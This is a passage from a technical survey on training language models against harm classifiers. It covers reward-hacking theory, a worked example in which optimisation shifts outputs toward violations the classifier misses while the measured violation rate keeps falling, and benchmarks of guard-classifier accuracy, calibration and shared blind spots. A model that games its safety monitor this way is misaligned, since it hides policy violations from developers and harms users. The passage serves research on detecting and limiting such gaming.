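How a predicted probability can enter training often depends first on what access developers have to the model that produces it. Lee and colleagues could reach their commercial judge only through an interface that returned probabilities, which rules out every method that needs the judge's gradients. Gumbel-softmax also requires the surrogate and generator to split text into the same tokens, because otherwise a blend of the generator's tokens has no counterpart in the surrogate. Most published guard classifiers would not meet this requirement for most generators. Tejaswi and colleagues treat mismatched vocabularies as needing separate handling.

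It is less clear which method needs less compute. A gradient method can learn from fewer samples, as the image results show, because each gradient carries much more information than a single number. But each sample takes more compute. Nel's 250 steps took about two hours with Gumbel-softmax and one hour with REINFORCE on the same processor.

Gradient methods exploit the surrogate's errors most directly, because the gradient of p gives the direction in which the score falls fastest, whether or not the text becomes more compliant. If a small, meaningless change lowers p more than removing the financial advice would, the gradient favours the meaningless change. Training that uses only the score can exploit an error only after the generator happens to produce a response that triggers it. This slows exploitation but doesn't prevent it, because each such response makes similar ones more likely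 in the next batch. Clark and colleagues see some benefit in faster exploitation, because quickly finding the gaps between the reward and the intended behaviour helps developers repair the reward.

Methods that use the classifier's gradient remain experimental for text. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes modern algorithms as relying on policy gradients, which include REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) presents policy gradients as the standard pipeline. Tejaswi and colleagues call reward gradients less developed for discrete diffusion models than for continuous ones. Nel's task was small, and *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* applies Gumbel-softmax to DNA and protein sequences, which are discrete but don't have to be readable text.

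Some recent work combines the two approaches. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) lets a language model reason in blended tokens drawn by Gumbel-softmax, but updates it with a variant of GRPO. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that current training treats a judge as a black box and discards its intermediate feedback, which they propose turning into denser rewards. Training on scores alone has spread quickly even in image and video generation, where gradients are easy to backpropagate. Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that build on the first successful use of GRPO in that field.

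## What theory says about optimising an imperfect predictor

Reward hacking is training that raises a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. For example, a language model may learn to lower the number of violations a classifier predicts without committing fewer violations. Theorists have studied when reward hacking can happen and how severe it can become.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

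Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that training uses in its place. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the averages of these rewards over the outputs of a generator $\pi$. The pair of rewards is hackable if the set of generators under consideration contains two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

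$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, the proxy ranks at least one pair of generators in the wrong order. For a violation surrogate, the proxy is $1-p$, and the true reward is 1 if the reference evaluation finds the output compliant and 0 if it finds a violation.

If a surrogate misses any violations, the surrogate and the true violation rate are a hackable pair. Suppose the surrogate assigns p = 1 to the violations it catches and p = 0 to everything else. For generator A, 10% of outputs are violations that the surrogate catches, and the rest comply. For generator B, 20% of outputs are violations that the surrogate misses, and the rest comply. The surrogate's estimated violation rate is 10% for A and 0% for B, although B breaks the policy twice as often.

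A surrogate with no misses can be hackable too. For example, it might score compliant outputs 0.1, mild violations 0.8 and blatant ones 0.9, so that every violation scores above every compliant output. A generator that writes only mild violations then averages 0.80, while one that writes blatant violations 95% of the time and complies otherwise averages 0.86. Minimising the surrogate's score therefore favours the generator that never complies over the one that complies 5% of the time.

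Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost universal. If every possible generator is allowed, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all generators exactly as the true reward does. On a single prompt, a non-constant classifier would have to give all violations the same score and all compliant outputs the same lower score, which a learned classifier will hardly ever do. The result still holds if we consider only generators that already do well on the proxy.

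The theory is less restrictive for a finite set of generators, such as a few saved checkpoints from one run. Skalse and colleagues claimed that such a set always has some useful unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition, which here requires that the generators' output distributions do not all lie on one line. Two distributions always lie on one line, so two generators fail this condition. If their true rewards differ, a proxy that tells them apart can only match the true order or reverse it. The corrected theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the developer's surrogate is one.

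The definition concerns whether hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, since training may never come near the generators that the proxy misranks. The definition is also little help in choosing between surrogates, because nearly all of them are hackable under it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to the generator from which training starts. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward on that generator's outputs. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then produces a generator with a lower true reward than the starting one. The definition therefore excludes proxies without this correlation, as well as mediocre results that are no worse than the starting generator's.

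### A generator with three kinds of output

A small example shows both the benefit and the harm of an imperfect surrogate. The starting generator produces 90% compliant outputs, 9% violations that the surrogate catches and 1% violations that it misses. The surrogate returns p = 1 for the violations it catches and p = 0 for everything else. Its correlation with the reference evaluation is 0.94.

If 10 of every 100 outputs violate the policy, and a classifier flags 9 of those and no compliant outputs, rejecting every flagged output leaves 90 compliant outputs and 1 violation. The violation rate falls from 10% to 1/91, or 1.1%. The classifier missed the remaining violation, so the share of violations that it misses rises from 10% to 100%. Lee and colleagues measured a milder form of this pattern in most of their training runs.

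However, developers usually combine the surrogate with a helpfulness score $h$. Suppose $h$ is 1 for violating outputs and 0 for compliant ones. This extreme case can arise when a user asks for something the policy forbids and the helpfulness model gives higher scores to outputs that answer the request. With a penalty of $2p$, the total reward $r = h - 2p$ is 0 for compliant outputs, −1 for caught violations and 1 for missed ones.

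Adding the usual KL penalty, with weight $\beta$ and starting generator $\pi_0$, gives the training objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe a wide range of training methods as attempts to solve this problem. It has an exact solution. Define

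$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best generator is $\pi^*$. Training multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

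At β = 1, the three weights are 0.9 for compliant outputs, 0.09 × e⁻¹ = 0.033 for caught violations and 0.01 × e = 0.027 for misses. Dividing by their sum, 0.960, gives the second row of the table.

| β | Compliant | Caught | Missed | True violation rate | Rate the surrogate reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 93.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
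| 0.455 | 90.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 37.7% | 0.03% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 0.03% |

Light optimisation lowers the true violation rate, which reaches its minimum of 6.25% at β ≈ 0.91. Below that value, missed violations increase faster than caught violations decrease. At β ≈ 0.455 the generator breaks the policy as often as it did at the start, but the rates of caught and missed violations have swapped. At β = 0.2 it breaks the policy in 62% of its outputs. The violation rate measured with the surrogate falls throughout, so a developer who watches only that rate sees steady improvement.

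A heavier penalty does not solve this, because it applies only to violations the surrogate catches. At β = 0.2, even an infinite penalty would leave about 62% of outputs in violation. A better surrogate helps more. If missed violations made up 0.1% of the starting outputs instead of 1%, the violation rate at β = 0.2 would be 14%. But lowering β to 0.137 would bring the rate back to 62%, because the exponential factor would grow about tenfold and cancel the improvement.

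### Conditions that produce gaming

With rejection alone, violations could not rise above 1.1%. Violations the classifier missed earned the same reward as compliant outputs, so the ratio between them stayed at 1 to 90. Training can lead the model to game the classifier only if something raises this ratio.

In the example, the helpfulness reward does this by rewarding violations. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for GRPO with two pass/fail rewards, such as correctness and brevity. In the paper's model, one action always earns the easy reward, while the other aims for the hard reward and sometimes fails. If the training reward treats the easy and hard rewards alike, the average GRPO update eventually drives the generator to the first action, even if it began by preferring the second.

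Their experiments with language models show the same effect. One model, trained on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward, answered an arithmetic problem in eight tokens and got it wrong. A four-billion-parameter model trained on the summed rewards solved 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct raised this to 58.1%.

That remedy relies on a trustworthy check of correctness. If the developer in the three-category example gave credit for helpfulness only to outputs that the surrogate passes, all the violations it misses would still receive that credit, and no compliant output would.

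Gaming can also occur without a second reward if the surrogate scores misses as safer than compliant outputs. Suppose p is 0.01 for misses, 0.05 for compliant outputs and 0.9 for caught violations, and the reward is 1 − p. Optimisation then multiplies the ratio of misses to compliant outputs by $e^{0.04/\beta}$. This factor is only 1.2 at β = 0.2, but it is 55 at β = 0.01, where violations reach 38%. GRPO's normalisation enlarges such small gaps, so they matter sooner.

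The surrogate may also misjudge outputs unlike its training data, and such outputs become more common as the generator changes. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately allow for this with a definition that lets the proxy and the true reward differ by any amount on outputs the starting generator rarely or never produces.

The formula for $\pi^*$ also suggests that training is more likely to find a surrogate's errors on outputs that the generator already produces often and that receive high reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this idea on language-model judges in GRPO training. It used a measure called exposure, which combines how often the generator produces a pattern with how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was the first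 in only six. Masking the pattern with the highest exposure delayed exploitation and shifted it to a different pattern. A surrogate's error rates on a fixed test set are therefore not enough to predict which errors training will exploit, because they don't measure how often this particular generator produces the outputs that trigger them.

### How far optimisation can raise a rare output

Best-of-n sampling can return an output only if it appears among the n draws. The chance that it appears at least once is at most n times its chance in a single draw, so

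$$\pi_n(x) \le n\, \pi_0(x).$$

The same bound applies to a whole category, such as all misses. In the example, misses have the highest reward, so best-of-n returns a miss whenever at least one appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This probability is 3.9% for n = 4, close to the bound of 4%, and 47% for n = 64, where the bound is 64%.

A similar limit holds for the KL-regularised optimum. If the reward always lies between 0 and 1, then $Z$ is at least 1 and $e^{r/\beta}$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which gives

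$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} = \frac{e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z} \le e^{1/\beta}.$$

For a reward with a wider range, the width of the range replaces the 1 in the exponent. In the three-category example, the reward runs from −1 to 1, so the bound is $e^{2/\beta}$.

These bounds are useful because they hold however inaccurate the surrogate is. A developer who knows that 0.1% of the starting generator's outputs are misses can be sure that best-of-16 will return a miss at most 1.6% of the time. With a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, at most 0.74% of the optimum's outputs are misses.

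But these bounds soon stop being useful as optimisation gets stronger. For a starting rate of 0.1%, the best-of-n bound reaches 100% at n = 1,000, and the exponential bound reaches it at β ≈ 0.145. Repeated selection multiplies the factors, so five rounds of best-of-4, each followed by training on the selected outputs, allow an increase of up to 4⁵ = 1,024 times. The exponential bound also requires a KL penalty and describes the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. GRPO's clipping can't replace the penalty because it limits how far the policy moves in each batch, not in total. Even if no batch raised a response's probability by more than 20%, 26 batches could raise it more than a hundredfold.

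Researchers more often describe the distance from the starting generator by its KL divergence. For best-of-n, many papers give this as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula comes from treating outputs as points on a continuous scale from worst to best. The rank $u$ of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, and the best of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density, which is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For n = 64 this is 3.2 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

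Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is generally only an upper bound. They assume a finite number of possible outputs, no two of which have the same reward. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula exceeds the true value by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. It is therefore nearly exact when each output is so rare that the n draws almost never repeat one, which is typical of long responses. For short responses, it can be far too high. With two equally likely outputs, such as "yes" and "no", the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

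Rare outputs can become much more common even when the KL divergence is small. Raising the frequency of a category of output from one in a million to one in a thousand can increase the KL divergence by as little as 0.006 nats.

### Whether a KL penalty protects

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove an impossibility result based on this weakness. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the proxy's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed but the true value is light-tailed, some generators achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true value.

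The construction is simple. Choose a high threshold $t$ and make outputs with a reward above it appear with total probability $c/t$. The average reward then rises by about $c$ or more, at a KL cost of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

Suppose $P(U>t) = t^{-3}$. With a gain of $c = 1$ and a threshold of $t = 1{,}000$, the KL divergence is 0.014 nats. With $c = 10$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it is only 0.0003 nats. Under a light tail such as $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$, the KL divergence for the first shift would be about 1 nat, and raising the threshold would not reduce it.

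Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. On ordinary text from a language model, the larger one's rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, despite a large KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out heavy tails.

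Even when a proxy's error is light-tailed, optimising the proxy can fail to improve the true value if the error depends on that value. Kwa and colleagues believe this dependence exists in real reward models. They give an example in which the proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones. The noise averages to zero, but the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores brings no improvement. They suggest this dependence explains why heavy optimisation lowered the true score in some experiments even though reward models appear light-tailed.

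Other theorists reach partly similar conclusions about Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which excessive optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and report that, with light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the counterexample about mediocre outputs, unless the two papers mean different things by the effect.

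Laidlaw and colleagues defend regularisation but would replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - 1\right].$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$, while χ² averages the ratio itself, so χ² penalises a large increase in the probability of a rare output far more. In the heavy-tailed construction above, the shift with a KL divergence of 0.014 nats has a χ² divergence of about 1,000, and the larger shift has one of about 100 million. As long as the reward has a finite variance, moving a little probability to extreme outputs can't raise the average reward much while keeping χ² small.

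Their main theorem turns the correlation r into a guarantee. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the changes in average reward from the starting generator, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the starting generator. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. In the three-category example, the combined reward $h - 2p$ has a correlation of 0.78 with compliance. At β = 1, the theorem guarantees that compliance rises by at least 3.0 percentage points, and the actual rise is 3.7. At β = 0.2, the theorem guarantees only that compliance falls by no more than 58 percentage points.

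The practical advantage of a χ² penalty over a KL penalty looks small so far for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a generator on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The median true reward was 16.37 for the starting generator, 9.16 after training without regularisation, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty. Both penalties prevented the fall in true reward, and the difference between their medians was smaller than the spread between KL runs.

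Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that this approach still trusts one particular proxy, and that its guarantee against the worst case is weak. They instead consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the starting generator, and train for the least favourable one. In the notation above, this gives a tighter bound:

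$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

The bound is exact in the three-category example because the surrogate's errors there are the most damaging possible with a correlation of 0.78. It gives a rise of 3.7 points at β = 1 and a fall of 52 points at β = 0.2.

Both guarantees depend on r, which a developer can estimate only with reference labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose it. They chose the value that gave the best worst-case result, and note that Laidlaw and colleagues chose theirs using the true reward, which a developer would not have. Neither theorem covers outputs that the starting generator never produces, because a correlation measured on the generator's outputs does not constrain the true reward of other outputs. Language models give almost every text at least a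 tiny probability, so for them the problem appears as enormous ratios between the trained model's probability for a text and the starting model's. The χ² divergence also counts harmless changes of style, so for real text the guarantee may be negative even when compliance has improved.

The papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Kwa et al. show that a small KL divergence cannot guarantee safety when errors have heavy tails, while Laidlaw et al. and Liu et al. show that a small χ² divergence can guarantee it if the proxy was good to begin with. None of the three papers shows that either penalty protects a generator that has moved far from its starting point.

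### What a bounded score changes

A violation probability and its reference label both lie between 0 and 1, so the surrogate's error can never exceed 1 in size. That rules out heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case. The true violation rate is also bounded, so by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, it can change by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. This limit is one percentage point at a divergence of 0.0002 nats and ten at 0.02 nats. A KL penalty therefore protects against this kind of harm only while the generator hardly moves. At β = 0.2 the example generator has moved 2.2 nats, where the limit exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the violation rate.

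Adding a reward model's helpfulness score to the penalty can remove this protection, because the score often has no upper limit and so makes the total reward unbounded again. Replacing p with the logit, the unbounded quantity from which a classifier calculates its probability, also makes the reward unbounded.

A bounded reward also does not prevent ordinary gaming, as the three-category example shows. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes the same problem in actual training. The generators trained on school mathematics problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. A judge that could not see the correct answers gave rewards between 0 and 1. The judge accepted more and more answers, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell.

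Bounding a reward can also hide differences in severity. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range, which removes its incentive to avoid huge losses. Violation probabilities have a similar limitation, since a rude remark and working instructions for a weapon can both score 0.99, and a surrogate that misses either one scores it as compliant. If a few violations cause most of the harm, the harm may be heavy-tailed even though the violation rate is not, and none of the bounds on that rate limits the harm.

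## Accuracy on fixed sets of human-labelled outputs

The limits on harm in the previous section depend on how many violations a surrogate misses before training begins. Developers usually estimate this from a fixed test set. They collect a few hundred or a few thousand responses, have people label each one harmful or harmless, and count how often the surrogate's labels differ from the human ones. Ideally, several people label each response independently, and a vote or a designated rater settles any disagreements.

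Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind the guard classifier Qwen3Guard, built one such set for its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The team had reasoning models answer prompts from an older test set, then labelled the reasoning and the answers by hand. Testing another classifier on an existing set costs very little. Lee and colleagues paid 14 cents to rescore 4,324 labelled items when a new version of their judge, Jev, came out.

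Most papers summarise the comparison as F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of violations caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of violations missed. A perfect classifier scores 100%. Like precision, F1 depends on how common violations are. The surrogate in the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, has an F1 of 89% on a set where 30% of outputs violate the policy, but an F1 of only 26% on a set where 1% do.

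### Scores of current classifiers

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compares the guard classifier from their start-up with others on six English test sets. HarmBench consists of responses to harmful requests, and XSTest of responses to harmless requests that sound dangerous. SafeRLHF and BeaverTails are large collections of questions and answers. Lenin and colleagues ran only their own model and took the scores for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Llama Guard from Qwen's report. The other scores come from *Shieldstral* (2026), which introduces a guard classifier of that name.

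| F1 in % | Parameters | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Responses* | | 400 | 5,978 | 3,021 | 446 | 813 | 1,689 | |
| *Share harmful* | | 50.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% | 17.5% | 48.5% | 16.7% | |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8B | 96.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 86.1 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
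| Shieldstral | 3B | 87.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4B | 85.3 | 63.2 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 84.5 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

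The averages all lie between 80% and 84%, except those of the two Llama Guards, and no classifier leads on every set. Size matters little. A version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters averages 81.3%, and Llama Guard 4 does slightly worse than its smaller predecessor. This makes small classifiers useful for scoring tens of thousands of responses in a training run, since they take less compute.

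HaloGuard's score probably overstates its accuracy. Lenin and colleagues chose its thresholds on these same six sets, which by their own check added only about 0.3 points. They also collected the errors that an earlier version made on the sets and generated new training examples to correct those kinds of error, excluding the test responses themselves and near-copies. HaloGuard was still trained to handle the particular difficulties of these sets, and the other classifiers may not have been.

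F1 also doesn't show whether a classifier tends to miss harmful outputs or flag harmless ones. On WildGuardTest, HaloGuard missed 30.1% of the harmful responses and raised false alarms on 4.9% of the harmless ones. On Aegis 2.0, with the same thresholds, it missed 7.9% and raised false alarms on 27.0%. The share of harmful responses missed differs almost fourfold between these two English test sets, so a developer can't infer from such results what share the classifier would miss on a new generator's outputs.

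Longer reasoning hasn't clearly improved accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, compared classifiers that answer at once with others that write out a rationale first. GuardReasoner, which wrote about 270 tokens of reasoning per item, reached an average F1 of 81.0% on responses, weighted towards larger test sets. Qwen3Guard reached 81.3% in about a twelfth of the time. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, found that the average F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-reading grader, fell from 91.2% at its lowest reasoning level to 82.8% at its highest, while the time per item rose from 8 to 63 seconds. They describe their task as moderating user inputs, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table.

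Public test sets arguably understate the value of a grader like this, because its main advantage is applying policies it has never seen. In OpenAI's *Technical report: Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the 20-billion-parameter version matched the correct labels for all the included policies at once on 43.6% of items, compared with 46.3% for a larger version and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI model. This measure is stricter than it looks, because a grader that is right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

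The evidence on how well graders adapt to new policies is mixed. On the benchmark that *Shieldstral* uses to test this, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found, using human-labelled data in five languages, that language-model judges mostly kept to their own boundary between safe and unsafe even when instructed to apply another. Both results could be true, because a grader that keeps to its own boundary will still score well on any new policy that largely agrees with it. A developer should therefore test the grader on cases where the policy departs from common notions of harm, such as a ban on financial advice.

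### Disagreement over the right answer

Even a perfect surrogate would not score 100% on these sets, because some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a random 5% of responses are mislabelled. A perfect surrogate would then have an F1 of 95% on a set where half the responses are harmful. With WildGuardTest's violation rate, its F1 would be only 86%, because many of the responses labelled harmful would actually be harmless. The best score on WildGuardTest in the table is 80.7%, so the room for improvement may be smaller than the gap to 100%.

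Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of HaloGuard made on benchmarks. They judged 66.6% to be genuine mistakes by the classifier, and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the test set and 18.1% to differences between the test set's policy and their own, with some errors counted twice. The reviewers had an interest in finding fewer mistakes by their own model, and they used their own policy as the standard. But even if they were too generous, wrong labels and policy differences probably account for a good part of the classifiers' published error rate.

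Qwen3Guard's scores depend on the choice of policy. It has a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies would allow and others would not. If controversial responses count as unsafe, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 70.5% on SafeRLHF and 92.1% on XSTest. If they count as safe, its F1 falls to 64.2% on SafeRLHF and rises to 93.7% on XSTest. Nearly every classifier scores low on SafeRLHF, and part of the reason may be that it was labelled to a different standard from the other sets. Qwen reports an F1 above 90% for a vote among several of its large models on a small validation set that people had labelled for the project, which hints that classifiers do better when the labels follow the policy they were built for.

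People disagree even when they work from the same guidelines. Lee and colleagues had two annotators label 200 responses from late in training and measured a Cohen's κ of 0.21, far below the 0.55 and 0.9 reported for the labelling efforts described earlier. The annotators gave the same label to about 85% of the responses that both could judge, but because harmful labels were rare, they would have agreed on about 81% by chance. A rough calculation from these figures gives one annotator's labels an F1 of about 30% when the other's are treated as the truth.

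The sample contained many borderline responses, so agreement on ordinary outputs should be better. But a surrogate's verdict matters most on borderline responses, where the practical ceiling on its measured accuracy can be very low. Agreement between two people is not a strict upper limit on that accuracy, since a classifier trained on many people's labels can match the majority more often than any one rater does. Even so, when raters can't agree on a response, the developer learns little from a surrogate's "error" on it.

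### Confident misses and second opinions

Developers can limit the damage from errors by accepting a cheap judge's verdict only when its confidence is high and sending the rest to a stronger judge. Lee and colleagues tested Jev this way, defining confidence as the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. They used 100 labelled responses from WildGuardTest to find the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of accepted verdicts were correct. That threshold was 0.93, so they accepted Jev's verdict if $p$ was below 0.07 or at least 0.93.

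On the remaining 1,609 responses, Jev referred 19.4% to the stronger judge. It confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses and confidently flagged none of the 1,342 harmless ones. Lee and colleagues set thresholds for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard that produced the same referral rate.

| Judge | F1 | Confident misses, of 267 | Confident false alarms | Confident misses at 30% referral | Expected calibration error |
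|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 76.8% | 30 (11.2%) | 0 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.2% | 29 (10.9%) | 4 | 20 | 0.049 |
| WildGuard | 76.3% | 33 (12.4%) | 1 | 26 | 0.056 |

At the lower rate of referral, the three judges are practically tied, since 30 misses among only 267 harmful responses are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 8% and 16%. Jev looks better at 30% referral. Raising its threshold to 0.99 reduces the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but the stronger judge then has to read 63% of all responses, which removes most of the saving. A newer version of Jev made 29 confident misses and again no confident false alarms, so every confident error by either version was a miss, the kind of error that training rewards.

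Combining two judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In that case, Llama Guard 3 would confidently miss 10.9% of any group of harmful responses, including about 3 of the 30 that Jev missed, but it missed 15 of them. WildGuard missed 16, compared with about 4 if errors were independent. A developer who ran WildGuard on everything Jev passed would therefore still confidently pass more than half of the violations Jev missed. Lee and colleagues also cite research in which small language-model judges repeated over 85% of the most confident errors made by models like Jev.

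Some responses are hard to recognise as harmful, and any classifier is likely to miss them. Classifiers trained on similar data may also have learned the same conventions about what counts as harm. If a harmless response is mislabelled as harmful, two accurate judges will both disagree with the label, and the test will count a shared miss. Given how many wrong labels Lenin and colleagues believe they found, this could explain some of the shared misses. A developer who uses a second judge to check for misses will underestimate them if both judges miss the same harmful responses.

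### Calibration

Jev's 30 confident misses are consistent with its low calibration error, because a calibrated judge that passes many responses with a small chance of harm should pass some harmful ones. Jev gave a confident verdict on about 1,297 responses. It confidently flagged at most 237 of these, because only 267 responses were harmful, 30 of those passed, and there were no false alarms. It therefore passed between 1,060 and 1,297 responses with a $p$ below 0.07, and 2.3% to 2.8% of them were harmful, which is in line with its stated probabilities.

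Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found much larger calibration errors in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Across the nine guard classifiers they tested, average errors on responses ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were among those that made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. On WildGuardTest, these two had errors of 11.1% and 15.9%, whereas Lee and colleagues measured 4.9% and 5.6% for the same classifiers on nearly the same responses. The gap probably comes from how each group extracted the probabilities or calculated the error, so comparing calibration errors across papers is unreliable.

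Developers can often reduce overconfidence without retraining. Temperature scaling, which Liu, Huang and colleagues found useful for responses, divides the logit of each probability by a constant $T$ fitted on labelled examples:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ changes a score of 0.99 to 0.91 and a score of 0.01 to 0.09. It doesn't change the order of the responses, so it can improve an estimate of the violation rate but can't remove the errors that training might exploit.

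### Other generators, styles, languages and topics

A classifier's accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses. When Liu, Huang and colleagues grouped responses by model, Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 60.0% on responses by Llama 2 to 91.2% on those by Starling, another open model. MD-Judge, another classifier, ranged from 55.6% to 92.6%. Part of this variation may arise because F1 drops when a model rarely produces violations. Calibration error also varied, from 5.8% to 39.4% for Llama Guard 2. Training changes the model that writes the responses, so existing test sets don't include responses from the newly trained version.

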